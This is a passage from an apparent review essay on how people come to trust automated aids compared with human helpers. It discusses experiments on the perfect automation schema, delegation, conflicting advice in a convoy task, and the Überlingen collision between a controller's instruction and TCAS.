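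On this view, the order in which the kinds of trust appear depends on how the two parties meet, not on whether one is a machine. Lee and See compare new operators with members of temporary teams, who must trust each other at once to work together ("swift trust"). A relief driver who arrives in a company uniform is in much the same position as the pump, because the passengers know why he is there before they have seen him drive. In virtual teams, whose members work at a distance, all the kinds of trust seem to appear at the start.

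More recent experiments have not reproduced the finding that faith is the best predictor of trust at first. Jieun Lee rebuilt the milk plant simulation and tested 12 male students, then another 12 engineering students, half of them women. Several participants let the plant fail, and she excluded their data. In the first experiment, dependability was the best predictor of trust at all four points she examined, the earliest being the first use of the automatic pump. In the second, dependability was the best predictor at three points, and faith was the best at the end of training. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, a journal article that appears to report the same two experiments, concludes that neither Muir's prediction nor the original finding holds.

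Jieun Lee attributes the difference to the spread of automation since the 1980s. Her first group left the pump on automatic for 64 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent in the original experiment. But one experiment had only six people and the others had about ten each, so a few individuals could change which rating ranked highest. The ratings also overlapped heavily. Asking how far operators could count on the pump to do its job, as the dependability question did, is close to asking how far they trusted it, so the two answers would be expected to correlate strongly.

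Her study of 56 drivers is a better test of initial trust, because they gave their first ratings after reading about the car and before driving it. Dependability accounted for 72 to 76 per cent of the variance in overall trust, faith for 66 to 67 per cent, and predictability for 41 to 45 per cent. However, the thesis prints the same question for dependability and faith, perhaps by mistake.

None of these drivers had seen the car do anything, so they must have inferred even their ratings of its predictability from the instructions. This fits Lee and See's explanation better than it fits any fixed sequence, because the drivers used the text to form opinions on everything they were asked about.

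### Whether trust in people carries over to machines

Tang and colleagues found evidence that people who trust others may regard a machine as a poor substitute, because they trust people for reasons that do not apply to machines, such as conscience. They also considered the possibility that people respond to machines socially, in which case a driver who assumes that strangers are honest should also tend to trust a hire car.

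The participants were 30 male students, about 20 years old on average, who all had driving licences but no experience of driver assistance. They filled in Rotter's scale of trust in people and, before driving, the Jian scale of trust in automation. The two scores correlated at −0.42, so students who trusted people more tended to trust the automation less initially.

This correlation is very uncertain because it comes from only 30 people. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.68 to −0.07, or from a strong relationship to almost none. The result also may not apply to women, older drivers or people who have used driver assistance. Tang and colleagues suggest that neurotic people project their social wariness onto machines, but the more neurotic students in their data scored higher on trust in people, which makes the negative correlation harder to interpret.

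There is indirect evidence that people who trust others more also trust technology more. Lee and See cite a comparison of countries by Huang and colleagues, in which differences in social trust accounted for over 64 per cent of the variance in internet adoption. However, people can adopt a technology without trusting it, and countries with more social trust may also differ from others in wealth or education. A pattern across countries also may not hold between drivers in the same country.

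In the larger experiments by McGrath and colleagues, a tendency to trust people was mostly not associated with higher trust in a system. This is less surprising given Lee and See's report that there does not seem to be a reliable relationship even between trusting people in general and trusting a specific person. If general trust does not predict a driver's trust in her passenger, it is unlikely to be a good guide to her trust in the car.

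Tang and colleagues also examined whether initial trust predicted the students' behavior. In a desktop simulator, the students dealt with obstacles under Level 4 automation, then while driving manually, and finally under Level 2 automation. Initial trust did not reliably predict how their monitoring, hazard detection or reaction time changed between the two automated conditions, and the correlations were all close to zero.

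This is weak evidence that initial trust has no effect on behaviour. Each automated condition contained only five real hazards, so a student's detection score could depend heavily on one or two of them. The analysis also used differences between two conditions, which combine the measurement error of both. Every student went through the conditions in the same order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison, though not the trust ratings made before driving. The display was on the windscreen at Level 4 but on a tablet beside the instruments at Level 2, which could by itself have changed where the students looked.

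Trust in people did predict how much more slowly students braked under Level 2 automation than when driving manually. Those who scored higher on Rotter's scale had longer delays. Tang and colleagues call this "social complacency", and suggest that people who readily depend on others may treat the automation as a teammate and make less effort, even if they say they distrust it. The finding came from an exploratory analysis of the same 30 students. The researchers used pupil size as an indirect measure of mental effort, but its change between the two automated conditions had almost no correlation with trust in people. They also did not ask whether anyone thought of the car as a teammate.

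## Whether people expect more of a machine than of a person

The perfect automation schema, the belief that machines work without error, is the best-known reason for thinking that people trust a new machine more than a new human helper. If people expect machines to be nearly perfect and other people to make mistakes, a machine's error violates their expectations more than a person's error does. Trust in the machine should therefore start higher and fall further after an error.

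Suppose a driver expects her navigation system to be right at 95 of 100 junctions and her passenger at 75. Each then sends her into a dead end. She expected some mistakes from her passenger, so his error changes her opinion of him little, but the system's error surprises her.

If the system and the passenger both turn out to be right at 85 junctions, a driver who simply corrects her expectations will end up trusting them equally. Surprise alone would not lower her trust in the system below her trust in the passenger. Yet *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) says the schema predicts that trust in a machine drops below trust in a person after a failure. For that to happen, people must also notice a machine's errors more than a person's, or treat one error as a sign that the whole machine is faulty.

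### The experiments that led to the schema

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) used the schema to explain why students' views of an automated aid did not match their use of it. Nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma each took part in one of three experiments with a visual detection task, in which an automated aid or another person could help them. The students said they favoured the automated aid, but during the task they were more likely to neglect it than the human aid. They also tended to rely on themselves, whichever aid they had.

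In a study that Dzindolet's group reported in 1999, students were about to look at 200 slides and decide whether each one showed a soldier. The experimenters promised half of them the decisions of a "contrast detector" and the other half the decisions of a previous participant, and warned both groups that the aid was not perfect. On average, the students predicted that the detector would make 14 errors and the previous participant 46. These predictions amount to 93 per cent correct for the machine and 77 per cent for the person, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

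The students made these predictions before using the aid, so the predictions are good evidence about initial expectations. They support both of the schema's claims, at least for a purpose-built device and a fellow student.

The schema reconciles what the students said with what they did by assuming that their trust changed. It assumes they began by expecting the machine to be nearly perfect, then saw it make mistakes, lost more trust in it than they would have lost in a person, and stopped using its advice. This fits the results, but Dzindolet and colleagues introduced the schema to explain them, so the same experiments cannot also test it.

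People can also neglect an aid for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In the 1999 work, students chose whether their reward would depend on their own decisions or the aid's, and many said they chose as they did because they felt obliged to rely on themselves. Of those with a human aid, 44 per cent gave this kind of reason, as did 17 per cent of those with an automated one. That feeling would lead people to neglect the human aid more, so it does not explain why students neglected the automated aid more in 2002.

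*Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust* (Madhavan and Wiegmann, 2007) builds a more general account on the same idea. As *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Langer, König and colleagues, 2022) summarises it, people expect a machine to serve its purpose almost perfectly because it was designed to, whereas they are unsure of a stranger's abilities, values and intentions. They also think of machines as unchanging and of other people as adaptable. As a result, they watch a machine more closely for errors and forgive it less.

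Unlike surprise alone, this account explains why a navigation system's error would count for more than a person's. A passenger who has sent the driver into a dead end may take more care at the next junction. But if the driver thinks the navigation system cannot change, she will expect it to make the same mistake whenever she comes back.

### High expectations and all-or-none beliefs

People hold the schema to different degrees. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describe a ten-item questionnaire from earlier research that divides it into two beliefs. One is high expectations, measured with items such as "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions". The other is all-or-none thinking, the belief that a machine either works perfectly or does not work at all, measured with items such as "If an automated system makes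 an error, then it is broken".

In the earlier research, scores for the two beliefs were only weakly correlated, so many people hold one without the other. A driver may think that her navigation system is almost always right and excuse a wrong turn. Another driver may not know whether his system is any good but be convinced that a working one would never make a mistake, and so switch it off after the first dead end.

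Only all-or-none thinking predicted how much trust people lost after a machine's errors. This does not fit well with the usual argument that high expectations cause the loss. The loss seems to come from a belief about what an error means, which people can hold even if they expect little of the machine.

The questionnaire covers only machines, so it cannot show that people judge each other more leniently than they judge machines. A driver who thinks a navigation system is broken when it makes a mistake may be just as quick to stop listening to a passenger who makes one.

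### Experiments in which people trusted a person more

Rieger and colleagues tested whether the schema also applied to artificial intelligence and found the opposite of what it predicts. They ran three online experiments, each with 300 participants after an attention check. Participants received advice from an AI system, conventional decision-support software or an experienced colleague. All read that their adviser was more than 90 per cent reliable.

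In the first experiment, participants decided how much money to lend to fictional applicants. They trusted the colleague most, and Rieger and colleagues wondered whether this was because the task relied on written information, whereas earlier research had mostly used visual detection. In the second experiment, participants therefore estimated how much of a simulated X-ray was brighter than a set level, which was a sign of possibly malignant tissue. Each X-ray still came with a patient's name, age, job and family status, which might have made human advice seem more fitting, so the third experiment used much the same task without patients. Participants estimated the share of orange pixels in an image that represented a container of reactive chemicals.

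Participants worked through ten cases. Half received only correct advice, and the other half received one obviously wrong recommendation in the seventh case, such as a full loan for an unemployed applicant with large debts. After the tenth case, all participants rated their trust in the adviser from 0 to 100.

| Task | Experienced colleague | AI | Decision-support software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 84.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
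| X-ray images | 82.6 | 65.7 | 69.6 |
| Chemical containers | 78.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 |

Participants trusted the colleague significantly more than each machine in all three tasks. One wrong recommendation lowered trust in the X-ray and chemical tasks, and perhaps slightly in the loan task, but trust in the machines fell no more than trust in the colleague. Rieger and colleagues call this pattern an "imperfect automation schema".

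Participants also underestimated how reliable their advisers were. Their average estimates were 85 per cent in the loan task, 77 per cent in the X-ray task and 75 per cent in the chemical task, although the advice had been right in at least nine of the ten cases they had just seen. People who believed that machines are nearly perfect would probably have given higher estimates.

Because people gave the ratings after ten cases, the ratings reflect learned as well as initial trust. But the machines' errors cannot explain why people trusted the colleague more. When Rieger et al. repeated part of the X-ray experiment using only correct advice, people still trusted the colleague more than either machine, on both the single rating and the Jian scale. According to the schema, people should trust a machine that has not yet made a mistake more than the colleague.

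The hiring experiment by Langer and colleagues comes closer to measuring initial trust. Their 121 participants, nearly all psychology students, imagined that they were choosing trainees for an insurance company. Either a colleague or an automated system gave them a shortlist in each of twelve rounds. Participants rated their trust after seeing the first shortlist, without learning how well the applicants would have done, and trusted the colleague more.

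Participants rated the system's ability lower than the colleague's but its integrity higher, because they thought it was less biased. They saw no difference in benevolence. The overall trustworthiness scores were therefore about equal. Ability seems to have mattered more than integrity when participants decided how much to trust their helper.

### Whether a machine's error costs more trust

Rieger and colleagues found that trust in the machine and in the person fell equally after errors, but this is weaker evidence against the schema than it seems. The schema predicts a larger fall for machines because people expect more of them. If participants expected more of the experienced colleague than of the machine, the schema's reason for predicting a larger fall did not apply. A fair test would compare a person with a machine that people trust more.

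In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2023), participants did a simulated X-ray task with advice from an AI system, a human expert or a human novice. The advice was perfect at first, then contained errors, then became perfect again. People trusted the expert most, the AI second and the novice least, and ranked their reliability in the same order. Trust grew, fell after the errors and then recovered, and participants were equally forgiving of all three.

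The schema was meant for cases in which people rate a machine above a person, as they rated the AI above the novice. Under the schema, the AI's errors should have reduced trust more than the novice's, but they did not. This is stronger evidence against the schema than anything in the 2022 experiments, although it comes from one online task.

An experiment with a robot also found no difference. Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, had 44 people lend real money to a partner who moved through a virtual maze collecting boxes. Participants believed the partner was either a person or a small humanoid robot, but the moves came from the same recordings. In the third and fourth of five rounds, some saw the partner run into buildings and wander into empty areas. For others, the partner kept back money or collected boxes that benefited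 only itself.

The effect of these failures did not depend on whether the partner was human. Over the five rounds, participants lent more to the robot than to the person. But with two kinds of partner and three kinds of failure, each group had only about seven people, so the experiment could have missed even a large difference in forgiveness.

In some cases, people have judged the human more harshly. Langer and colleagues gave participants shortlists made up mostly of men in rounds five to eight, and trust in the human colleague fell more than trust in the system. Trust in the colleague also recovered more after an apology. But a biased shortlist is a different kind of failure from a wrong answer, and participants may have seen prejudice in the colleague and only a technical fault in the system. In *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support* (2023), which also tested a mostly male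 shortlist, people did not judge the failure differently according to the kind of support.

Bias cannot be the whole explanation, because an ordinary mistake can have the same effect. In a laboratory construction task, people initially trusted a humanlike robot less than a human teammate, but a mistake by the human lowered trust more sharply than one by the robot.

Earlier research found that a first error damages trust in machines more than trust in people, and Langer and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet's group among others. Researchers still use the schema to interpret new results. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) suggests that the schema may be why people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect machines. But in Rieger and colleagues' loan task, participants underestimated a human colleague's reliability as much as the machines', so a belief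 about machines is not needed to explain the underestimation.

### The skill people assume

The human aids in these experiments differed greatly in skill. In Dzindolet's 1999 work, the person was a previous participant, probably another student with no special training, and the machine was a detector built for the task. The colleague in the 2022 experiments had considerable experience with similar cases and knew which details to look at. A driver makes a similar distinction when she trusts her navigation system over another visitor to the town, but trusts a local taxi driver over both.

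Both sets of results fit a ranking of expert first, AI second and novice third. The machine scored above an untrained person in Dzindolet's work and below an experienced one in the 2022 experiments. Whether people trust machines more than people therefore depends on which person they have in mind. The claim that people expect others to make mistakes seems true when the other person is a novice, but much less so when they are an expert.

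When people judge an adviser's skill, they must consider more than how often the adviser is right. Rieger and colleagues described all their advisers as more than 90 per cent reliable, and participants in the loan task rated the colleague and the machines as similarly reliable but still trusted the colleague more. They may have thought that an experienced person would cope better with an unusual applicant, an advantage that ten ordinary cases would not reveal.

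Responsibility is another possible reason. In the loan task, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far the adviser took responsibility for its actions. The colleague averaged 5.1, the AI 3.7 and the software 3.4. But responsibility cannot account for the whole ranking, because people trusted the novice less than the AI, even though a novice can also take responsibility for a decision.

People can also trust a human aid more at first when no success rate is stated. Langer and colleagues gave participants either a human colleague or an automated system to help choose job applicants. They told some participants that this helper usually did good work but could make errors, and told the others nothing about the quality of its work. Overall, participants initially trusted the human colleague more. They may have assumed that anyone doing this job knew how to choose applicants, or they may have thought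 that hiring was unsuitable work for a machine.

### The task and the date

Many researchers expect people to prefer machines for measurement and detection, and to prefer humans for decisions about other people. The hiring experiments fit this view. In *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support*, participants also trusted fully automated support less than human support in decisions about hiring and bonuses. When a person and a machine shared the work, participants trusted them about as much as a person alone.

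The experiments by Rieger and colleagues do not fit the idea that people want human judgement mainly for decisions about other people. The colleague's lead over the AI should then have been largest for loans, but it was 8 points for loans, 17 for X-rays and 12 for containers. These were separate groups of participants, so the exact differences deserve little weight, but the AI was clearly not ahead in image analysis.

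Participants trusted all advisers more in the loan task than in the other two. Rieger and colleagues suggest that a bad loan seems less dangerous than a missed cancer or a chemical accident, and that people may have found the loan decisions easier to follow. Either explanation could matter in driving, where a wrong turn adds minutes to a trip but a steering error can kill. Neither explains why people trusted the colleague most.

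Changing attitudes to technology could also explain why the older and newer results differ. Dzindolet's students took part around the turn of the century, while Rieger and colleagues collected their data between November 2020 and April 2021, after people had had two more decades to be disappointed by computers. However, a 1973 report had already found negative expectations of automation, so attitudes did not simply decline from early enthusiasm.

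The more recent experiments also disagree with one another, as the next comparison shows, so the date alone cannot explain the conflict. The 2020–21 ratings are still limited evidence about current attitudes, because participants gave them before chatbots came into wide use and "artificial intelligence" may now bring a different kind of system to mind.

### Stated trust and actual choices

Dzindolet's students said they favoured the machine but relied more on the person. In later experiments, people have said they trusted the person more but treated both much alike. In the loan task, participants' final decisions were about as close to the machines' recommendations as to the colleague's. In the hiring experiment, 85 per cent of participants accepted the colleague's first shortlist and 82 per cent accepted the system's, despite the clear difference in trust.

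People may even prefer a machine to a person when they must choose between them. In *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), participants could delegate a prediction to an algorithm or another person, and knew that both were equally accurate. They chose the algorithm in 66 per cent of cases, and that share rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust the recommendation afterwards. They also followed the algorithm's recommendations more closely than the person's, although the two were almost always identical.

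The results may differ partly because the studies presented the advisers differently. Participants in the experiments by Rieger and by Langer each had a single adviser, so they never had to weigh a person against a machine. Those who delegated a prediction chose between a person and a machine, and were told that the two were equally accurate. That information may have removed the advantage an expert gains from being assumed to be skilled.

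The mismatch between ratings and choices also casts doubt on the original rationale for the schema. Dzindolet and colleagues used a fall in trust to explain why students neglected a machine they had favoured, but people's stated trust often doesn't match their behaviour even when they haven't seen the machine fail.

### Human and automated drivers

Most of this evidence comes from people judging images, loans or job applicants on a screen. In one small driving comparison, a person and an automated system drove passengers along the same course, with 11 passengers in a research vehicle and 24 in a simulator. Passengers in both settings trusted the human driver more. Their skin conductance, a sign of arousal, also tended to be lower with the human, although that difference was less certain.

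In the simulator, the human and the automated system drove in the same way, so better driving cannot explain the difference in ratings, but the skill passengers assumed the human driver had may explain it. Passengers have usually ridden with many competent drivers and would expect the driver of a research vehicle to be competent too, while few have much experience of being driven by a machine. As in the online experiments, the ratings reflect both the ride and what passengers believed beforehand.

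A passenger hands over decisions that someone taking advice would still make. Rieger and colleagues found that handing over the decision could reverse people's preferences between human and machine. They asked participants how willing they would be to let the adviser alone judge their own loan application or X-ray, or the containers at a chemical store near their home. In each case, at least one of the machines scored higher than the colleague. For loans, the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 were 3.9 for the software, 3.7 for the AI and 2.8 for the colleague.

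Rieger and colleagues suggest that people who are being judged value a machine's consistency and lack of personal bias. A loan applicant has reason to worry about prejudice, but a car passenger mostly worries about crashing, which may be why the passengers still preferred a person. Even for loans, all three averages were below the midpoint of the scale, so participants were not keen to leave the decision entirely to anyone.

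## Delegating control and choosing between conflicting advice

A tired driver can switch on lane centring or let her passenger take the wheel. Either way, she delegates part of the driving and can take it back later. If the car scrapes a kerb, she can blame her passenger, but with lane centring she is still the driver and can blame only herself. That difference may affect how readily people delegate driving, however skilled they think the machine or the person is.

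### Delegating to a machine or a colleague

Lewandowsky and colleagues report two experiments on this kind of choice in *The dynamics of trust*. Both used the simulated pasteurisation plant, where participants could hand control of a pump to a machine or to a supposed colleague. The same controller ran the pump in either case.

In the first experiment, participants delegated more to either partner when they trusted it more, but the relationship was weaker with the supposed colleague. Suppose a driver loses the same amount of trust in lane centring and in a passenger who has taken the wheel, after each drifts towards the kerb. If she behaves like the participants, she is more likely to switch off lane centring than to ask the passenger for the wheel back.

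In the second experiment, people who expected to be seen as untrustworthy handed over more control, but only to a human partner. Someone who thinks a colleague doubts her ability may feel she shouldn't keep control of the pump, whereas an automatic controller has no opinion of her to worry about.

Lewandowsky and colleagues conclude that people would work together better if they judged more accurately how others see them. A capable operator who wrongly believes that her colleagues doubt her may give away work she would have done well. The finding also suggests that how often people delegate is a poor measure of whether they trust a person or a machine more. Two drivers may trust the same passenger equally, but the one who thinks the passenger considers her a bad driver may hand over the wheel sooner.

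### Whether people share responsibility with a machine

Trust may have predicted delegation to the machine better than delegation to a person because operators feel they share responsibility only with a human partner, an idea Lee and See take from Lewandowsky and colleagues. An operator who alone must answer for a spoiled batch of milk has reason to base her decision closely on whether the machine can do the job. With a colleague, she may also consider who would take the blame and what that colleague would think of her.

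Later research gives this explanation little support. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) used a version of the dictator game in which two decision-makers, either two people or a person and a machine, jointly chose how to divide money with someone who had no say. Participants with a human partner felt no less responsible or guilty than those with a machine partner, and their choices were much the same. If people share responsibility only with other people, those with a human partner should have felt less responsible and less guilty.

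However, dividing money takes no skill, whereas an operator who hands over control of a pump has to judge whether her partner can run it. She may also feel differently about responsibility when the partner can fail.

People may also share responsibility with a machine to some extent. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, participants felt less in control of an outcome, and less responsible for it, when a virtual partner was present than when they acted alone. However, they also perceived a shorter delay between their action and its result when the partner was present, which the researchers took as an indirect sign of a stronger sense of agency. Because the experiment compared having a virtual partner with acting alone, it does not show whether a human partner would have made people feel even less responsible.

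Responsibility may be a more pressing question in moral decisions than in controlling a milk pump. *Capable but Amoral* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) compared human and AI experts who either advised on an ethical decision or made it. Participants considered the human more morally trustworthy but less capable, which would give someone deciding whether to delegate such a decision a reason to choose either one.

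### A map against an intelligence officer

An operator who delegates deals with one partner, but a driver whose navigation system shows a left turn while her passenger says to go straight must choose between two aids. In *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, Lyons and Stokes (2011) studied this kind of conflict using Convoy Leader, a computer task in which participants choose a route for a military convoy.

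A convoy has to cross a hostile city. An automated map shows where roadside bombs have been found and where insurgents are active, so it implicitly points to the route with the fewest threats. An intelligence officer explicitly recommends a different route.

Lyons and Stokes gave 40 participants scenarios with low, moderate and high risk, which depended on how exposed the routes were to attack. Participants followed the officer less when the risk was higher, which suggests that they relied more on the map. Yet their stated intentions to rely on the officer and on the map did not differ. The perfect automation schema, a belief that machines rarely err, could explain the choices, but it should have affected the stated intentions too.

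Pearson, Welk and colleagues questioned in *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids* (2016) whether the officer's recommendations were consistent across scenarios. If his advice was less convincing in the dangerous scenarios, participants may have followed him less for that reason. They also considered 40 participants too few.

In their own version, 126 students, 19 years old on average, each made a single decision. The officer appeared in a 30-second video, and his information came from a separate source. Students saw the map first, the officer first, or both together. They could also choose a third route that neither recommended. After choosing, they rated their trust in the officer and in the map, their workload and the risk.

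Students who perceived more risk trusted the officer modestly more. Their trust was about a fifth of a standard deviation higher for each additional standard deviation of perceived risk. Perceived risk was not related to trust in the map. Slightly more students followed the officer than the map, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Students who reported a higher workload trusted the map less. Pearson and colleagues suggest that busy people have less capacity to judge whether an automated tool is trustworthy. The finding is tentative because answers to the workload questionnaire were inconsistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha of 0.49). One item measured physical effort, which meant little in a task done with a mouse.

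The students had also responded to ten items about trusting other people, such as "I believe in human goodness". Those with higher scores trusted both the officer and the map more. This result comes from a larger sample than Tang and colleagues' study of 30 student drivers, which found the opposite. But a military map records what other people have observed, so trust in people may carry over to it more easily than to a car that steers itself.

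### Why risk had different effects

Lyons and Stokes found that participants relied less on the officer when risk was high, while Pearson and colleagues found that people who perceived more risk trusted him more. Both results can hold, partly because reliance is a behaviour and trust is an attitude. A participant can rate the officer and the map as equally trustworthy, but she still has to send the convoy down one road. If her trust in the officer rises from moderate to high but she finds the map even more convincing, she will choose the map's route.

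The two experiments also treated risk differently. Lyons and Stokes varied the danger between scenarios and compared the choices people made. In the later experiment, all the students faced the same situation, but some found it more dangerous than others did. A student who took the officer's warnings seriously might both trust him and see more danger. The students rated the risk after choosing a route and rating their trust, so the data cannot show whether perceived risk increased trust or the reverse.

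The map itself may matter most, because it showed bomb sites and enemy territory but left participants to compare the routes. Pearson and colleagues acknowledge that it was not true automation. A navigation system that displays a left turn has already compared the routes, whereas participants who followed the convoy map relied partly on its data and partly on their own reading of it. The lower reliance on the officer when risk was high may therefore mean that people preferred to judge for themselves.

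Experienced soldiers seem to judge for themselves more often. *Leading the Convoy* compares 126 students, apparently the same ones, with 29 members of US special operations forces, whose average age was 38. The soldiers were significantly more likely to choose the route that neither the officer nor the map recommended. They also perceived less risk and reported less workload. People who know the job may therefore see the choice between a person and a machine differently, because they can also rely on their own judgment.

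### Which source the students trusted more

It is unclear from the ratings in the 2016 experiment whether students trusted the officer or the map more, because two papers on the experiment report the same averages for different variables. The second paper is *In Automation We Trust*, by Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn.

| Average | Variable in *Differences in Trust* | Variable in *In Automation We Trust* |
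|---|---|---|
| 67.4 | Trust in the officer | Workload |
| 47.8 | Perceived risk | Trust in the map |
| 31.1 | Trust in the map | Trust in the officer |
| 4.5 | General trust in people | General trust in people |
| 3.1 | Workload | Perceived risk |

According to the labels in one paper, the officer's score is more than twice the map's, but according to the labels in the other, the map's score is about one and a half times the officer's.

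The regression results help to show which labels are right. A standardised coefficient equals the raw coefficient multiplied by the predictor's standard deviation and divided by the outcome's. For general trust in people as a predictor of trust in the officer, both papers give a raw coefficient of 0.51 and a standardised one of 0.50, so the two variables must have almost equal standard deviations. They are 9.30 and 9.38 in *Differences in Trust*, but 1.79 and 5.48 in *In Automation We Trust*. The averages of 67.4 for the officer and 31.1 for the map are therefore probably correct.

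Even with the correct labels, the scores would not show which source students trusted more. The officer's score came from about 20 questions designed for trust in people, and the map's from 11 questions designed for trust in machines. If the scores are totals, as their size implies, the average answer was between 3.2 and 3.5 out of 5 for the officer and 2.8 for the map. But a fair comparison would require asking the same questions about both.

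### The Überlingen collision

Both papers open with a 2002 mid-air collision, which they attribute partly to a pilot trusting a person over an automated system. The official investigation by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau, supports a more complicated explanation (*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004). The BFU reconstructed the events from flight recorders, radar data and radio recordings.

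On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing cargo aircraft was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. Both were at about 36,000 feet, and their paths crossed at right angles near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart.

Both aircraft also had a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which works independently of controllers. TCAS first warns the crew that another aircraft is near. If a collision still threatens, it tells the crew to climb or descend, aloud and on a display. The systems in the two aircraft coordinate their first commands, so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The pilot, rather than TCAS, flies the manoeuvre, and has to switch off the autopilot and begin the climb or descent within five seconds.

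| Time (UTC) | Controller and TCAS | Crews |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic | The Tupolev crew already has the Boeing in sight |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly | The Tupolev's commander orders a descent while the controller is still speaking |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend | The Tupolev begins to descend, and the Boeing does so about two seconds later |
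| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction | The Tupolev's commander acknowledges it and the descent continues |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster | The Boeing descends faster |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster | The Tupolev keeps descending |
| 21:35:32 | | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

The Boeing pilots followed TCAS, but they did not have to reject human advice, because the controller gave his instruction only to the Tupolev.

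The Tupolev's commander that night was an instructor in the right-hand seat, and another captain was flying. A copilot with no duties on the flight sat behind them. When TCAS commanded a climb, the copilot pointed it out, and the instructor replied that the controller was guiding them down. The captain then pulled back on the controls, which stopped the descent from getting steeper. A second later the controller repeated his instruction to descend, and the captain soon pushed the controls forward again. The copilot spoke up again when TCAS commanded a faster climb, but the others did not discuss it.

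The controller did not know about the TCAS commands, because the system did not transmit them to the ground. His colleague was resting, so he was working at two desks on two radio frequencies while trying to arrange a third aircraft's approach with a faulty telephone. The BFU calculated that he should have told the Tupolev to descend at least a minute before he did. He also told its crew that the other aircraft was ahead to the right, when it was on the left. The Boeing crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision, but he did not hear the message.

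TCAS can reverse its commands during an encounter only under certain conditions. For example, the aircraft must already be more than 100 feet apart in altitude in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing did not meet these conditions as they descended together, so TCAS kept commanding the Tupolev to climb.

### Trust, training and rules in the cockpit

The BFU gives three possible reasons for the instructor's decision but could not determine which applied. He may have had high expectations of the controller. He may have had reservations about TCAS, including doubts about whether it entitled him to disregard a controller's instruction. Or he may not have known that TCAS normally commands the other aircraft to do the opposite.

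Only the first two reasons concern trust. High expectations of a controller would be consistent with the experiments in which people trusted an experienced colleague more than a machine. But a pilot who did not know how TCAS coordinates two aircraft could have thought well of the system and still seen no particular danger in descending.

The order of the instructions also mattered. The controller began speaking seven seconds before TCAS issued its command, and the Tupolev started to descend just as the command sounded. The crew had been discussing the other aircraft for more than a minute and must have been relieved to hear that the controller had a solution. The BFU assumes that they would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend. If so, they would have followed the machine's advice without any change in their opinions of controllers or machines.

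Neither crew had practised responding to a controller who contradicted TCAS. The Tupolev's pilots had taken an approved TCAS course in late 2000, but they had never practised following its commands because the flight simulators available to them lacked the equipment. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights. The Boeing pilots had practised with TCAS in a simulator, and their course warned against manoeuvring opposite to a command.

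The written rules were contradictory. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS command, but it also described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an aid for when the crew had no contact with a controller. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, so a reader could conclude that the controller's instructions took priority. Guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, left pilots free to use their own judgement. In ordinary flight a controller's instructions are binding, so a pilot who was unsure had good reason to obey them.

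Rank helped settle the disagreement in the cockpit. The BFU thinks the copilot probably understood TCAS well and favoured climbing, but he had no official role, and the instructor had chosen to descend without consulting the others. The Tupolev's descent therefore reflects the instructor's decision and his authority over the crew, and does not show that all the pilots trusted the controller more than TCAS.

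The BFU named two immediate causes, the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS command. It attributed both to wider failings, including the unclear rules and the practice of leaving one controller alone at night. Because so many other factors contributed, the collision is weak evidence that pilots trust people more than machines.

Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS commands even if a controller contradicts them, unless this would be too dangerous. TCAS works properly only if both crews follow it, so its protection is unreliable if each pilot decides whether to obey based on how much he trusts it. ICAO now gives TCAS priority, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, an article for pilots. The BFU also called for training to increase pilots' confidence in the system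 and a data link to show controllers its commands.

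## How errors and experience change trust

Unlike the Tupolev's crew, who had seconds to choose between a controller and a machine, most operators use the same aid many times and can revise their opinion of it after each result. Lee and Moray studied this process in two papers (1992 and 1994), using a simulated pasteurisation plant.

### Trust from one trial to the next

In the 1992 experiment, participants ran two pumps and a heater and could set each to automatic or manual control. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that they completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. A pump responded inaccurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

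Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings. In simplified notation, it is:

Trust(t) = φ × Trust(t−1) + a₁ × Performance(t) + a₂ × Performance(t−1) + b₁ × Fault(t) + b₂ × Fault(t−1) + e(t)

Here t is the current trial and t−1 is the previous one. Performance is the plant's output, Fault is the size of any pump fault (zero if the pump works properly), and e(t) is the part of the trust rating that the other terms don't explain. The coefficient φ sets how much of the previous trial's trust carries over. The other coefficients set how strongly output and faults change trust in the same trial and in the next one. In the version printed in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024), a₂ is a₁ multiplied by another constant, so the delayed effect of performance is a fixed fraction of its immediate effect.

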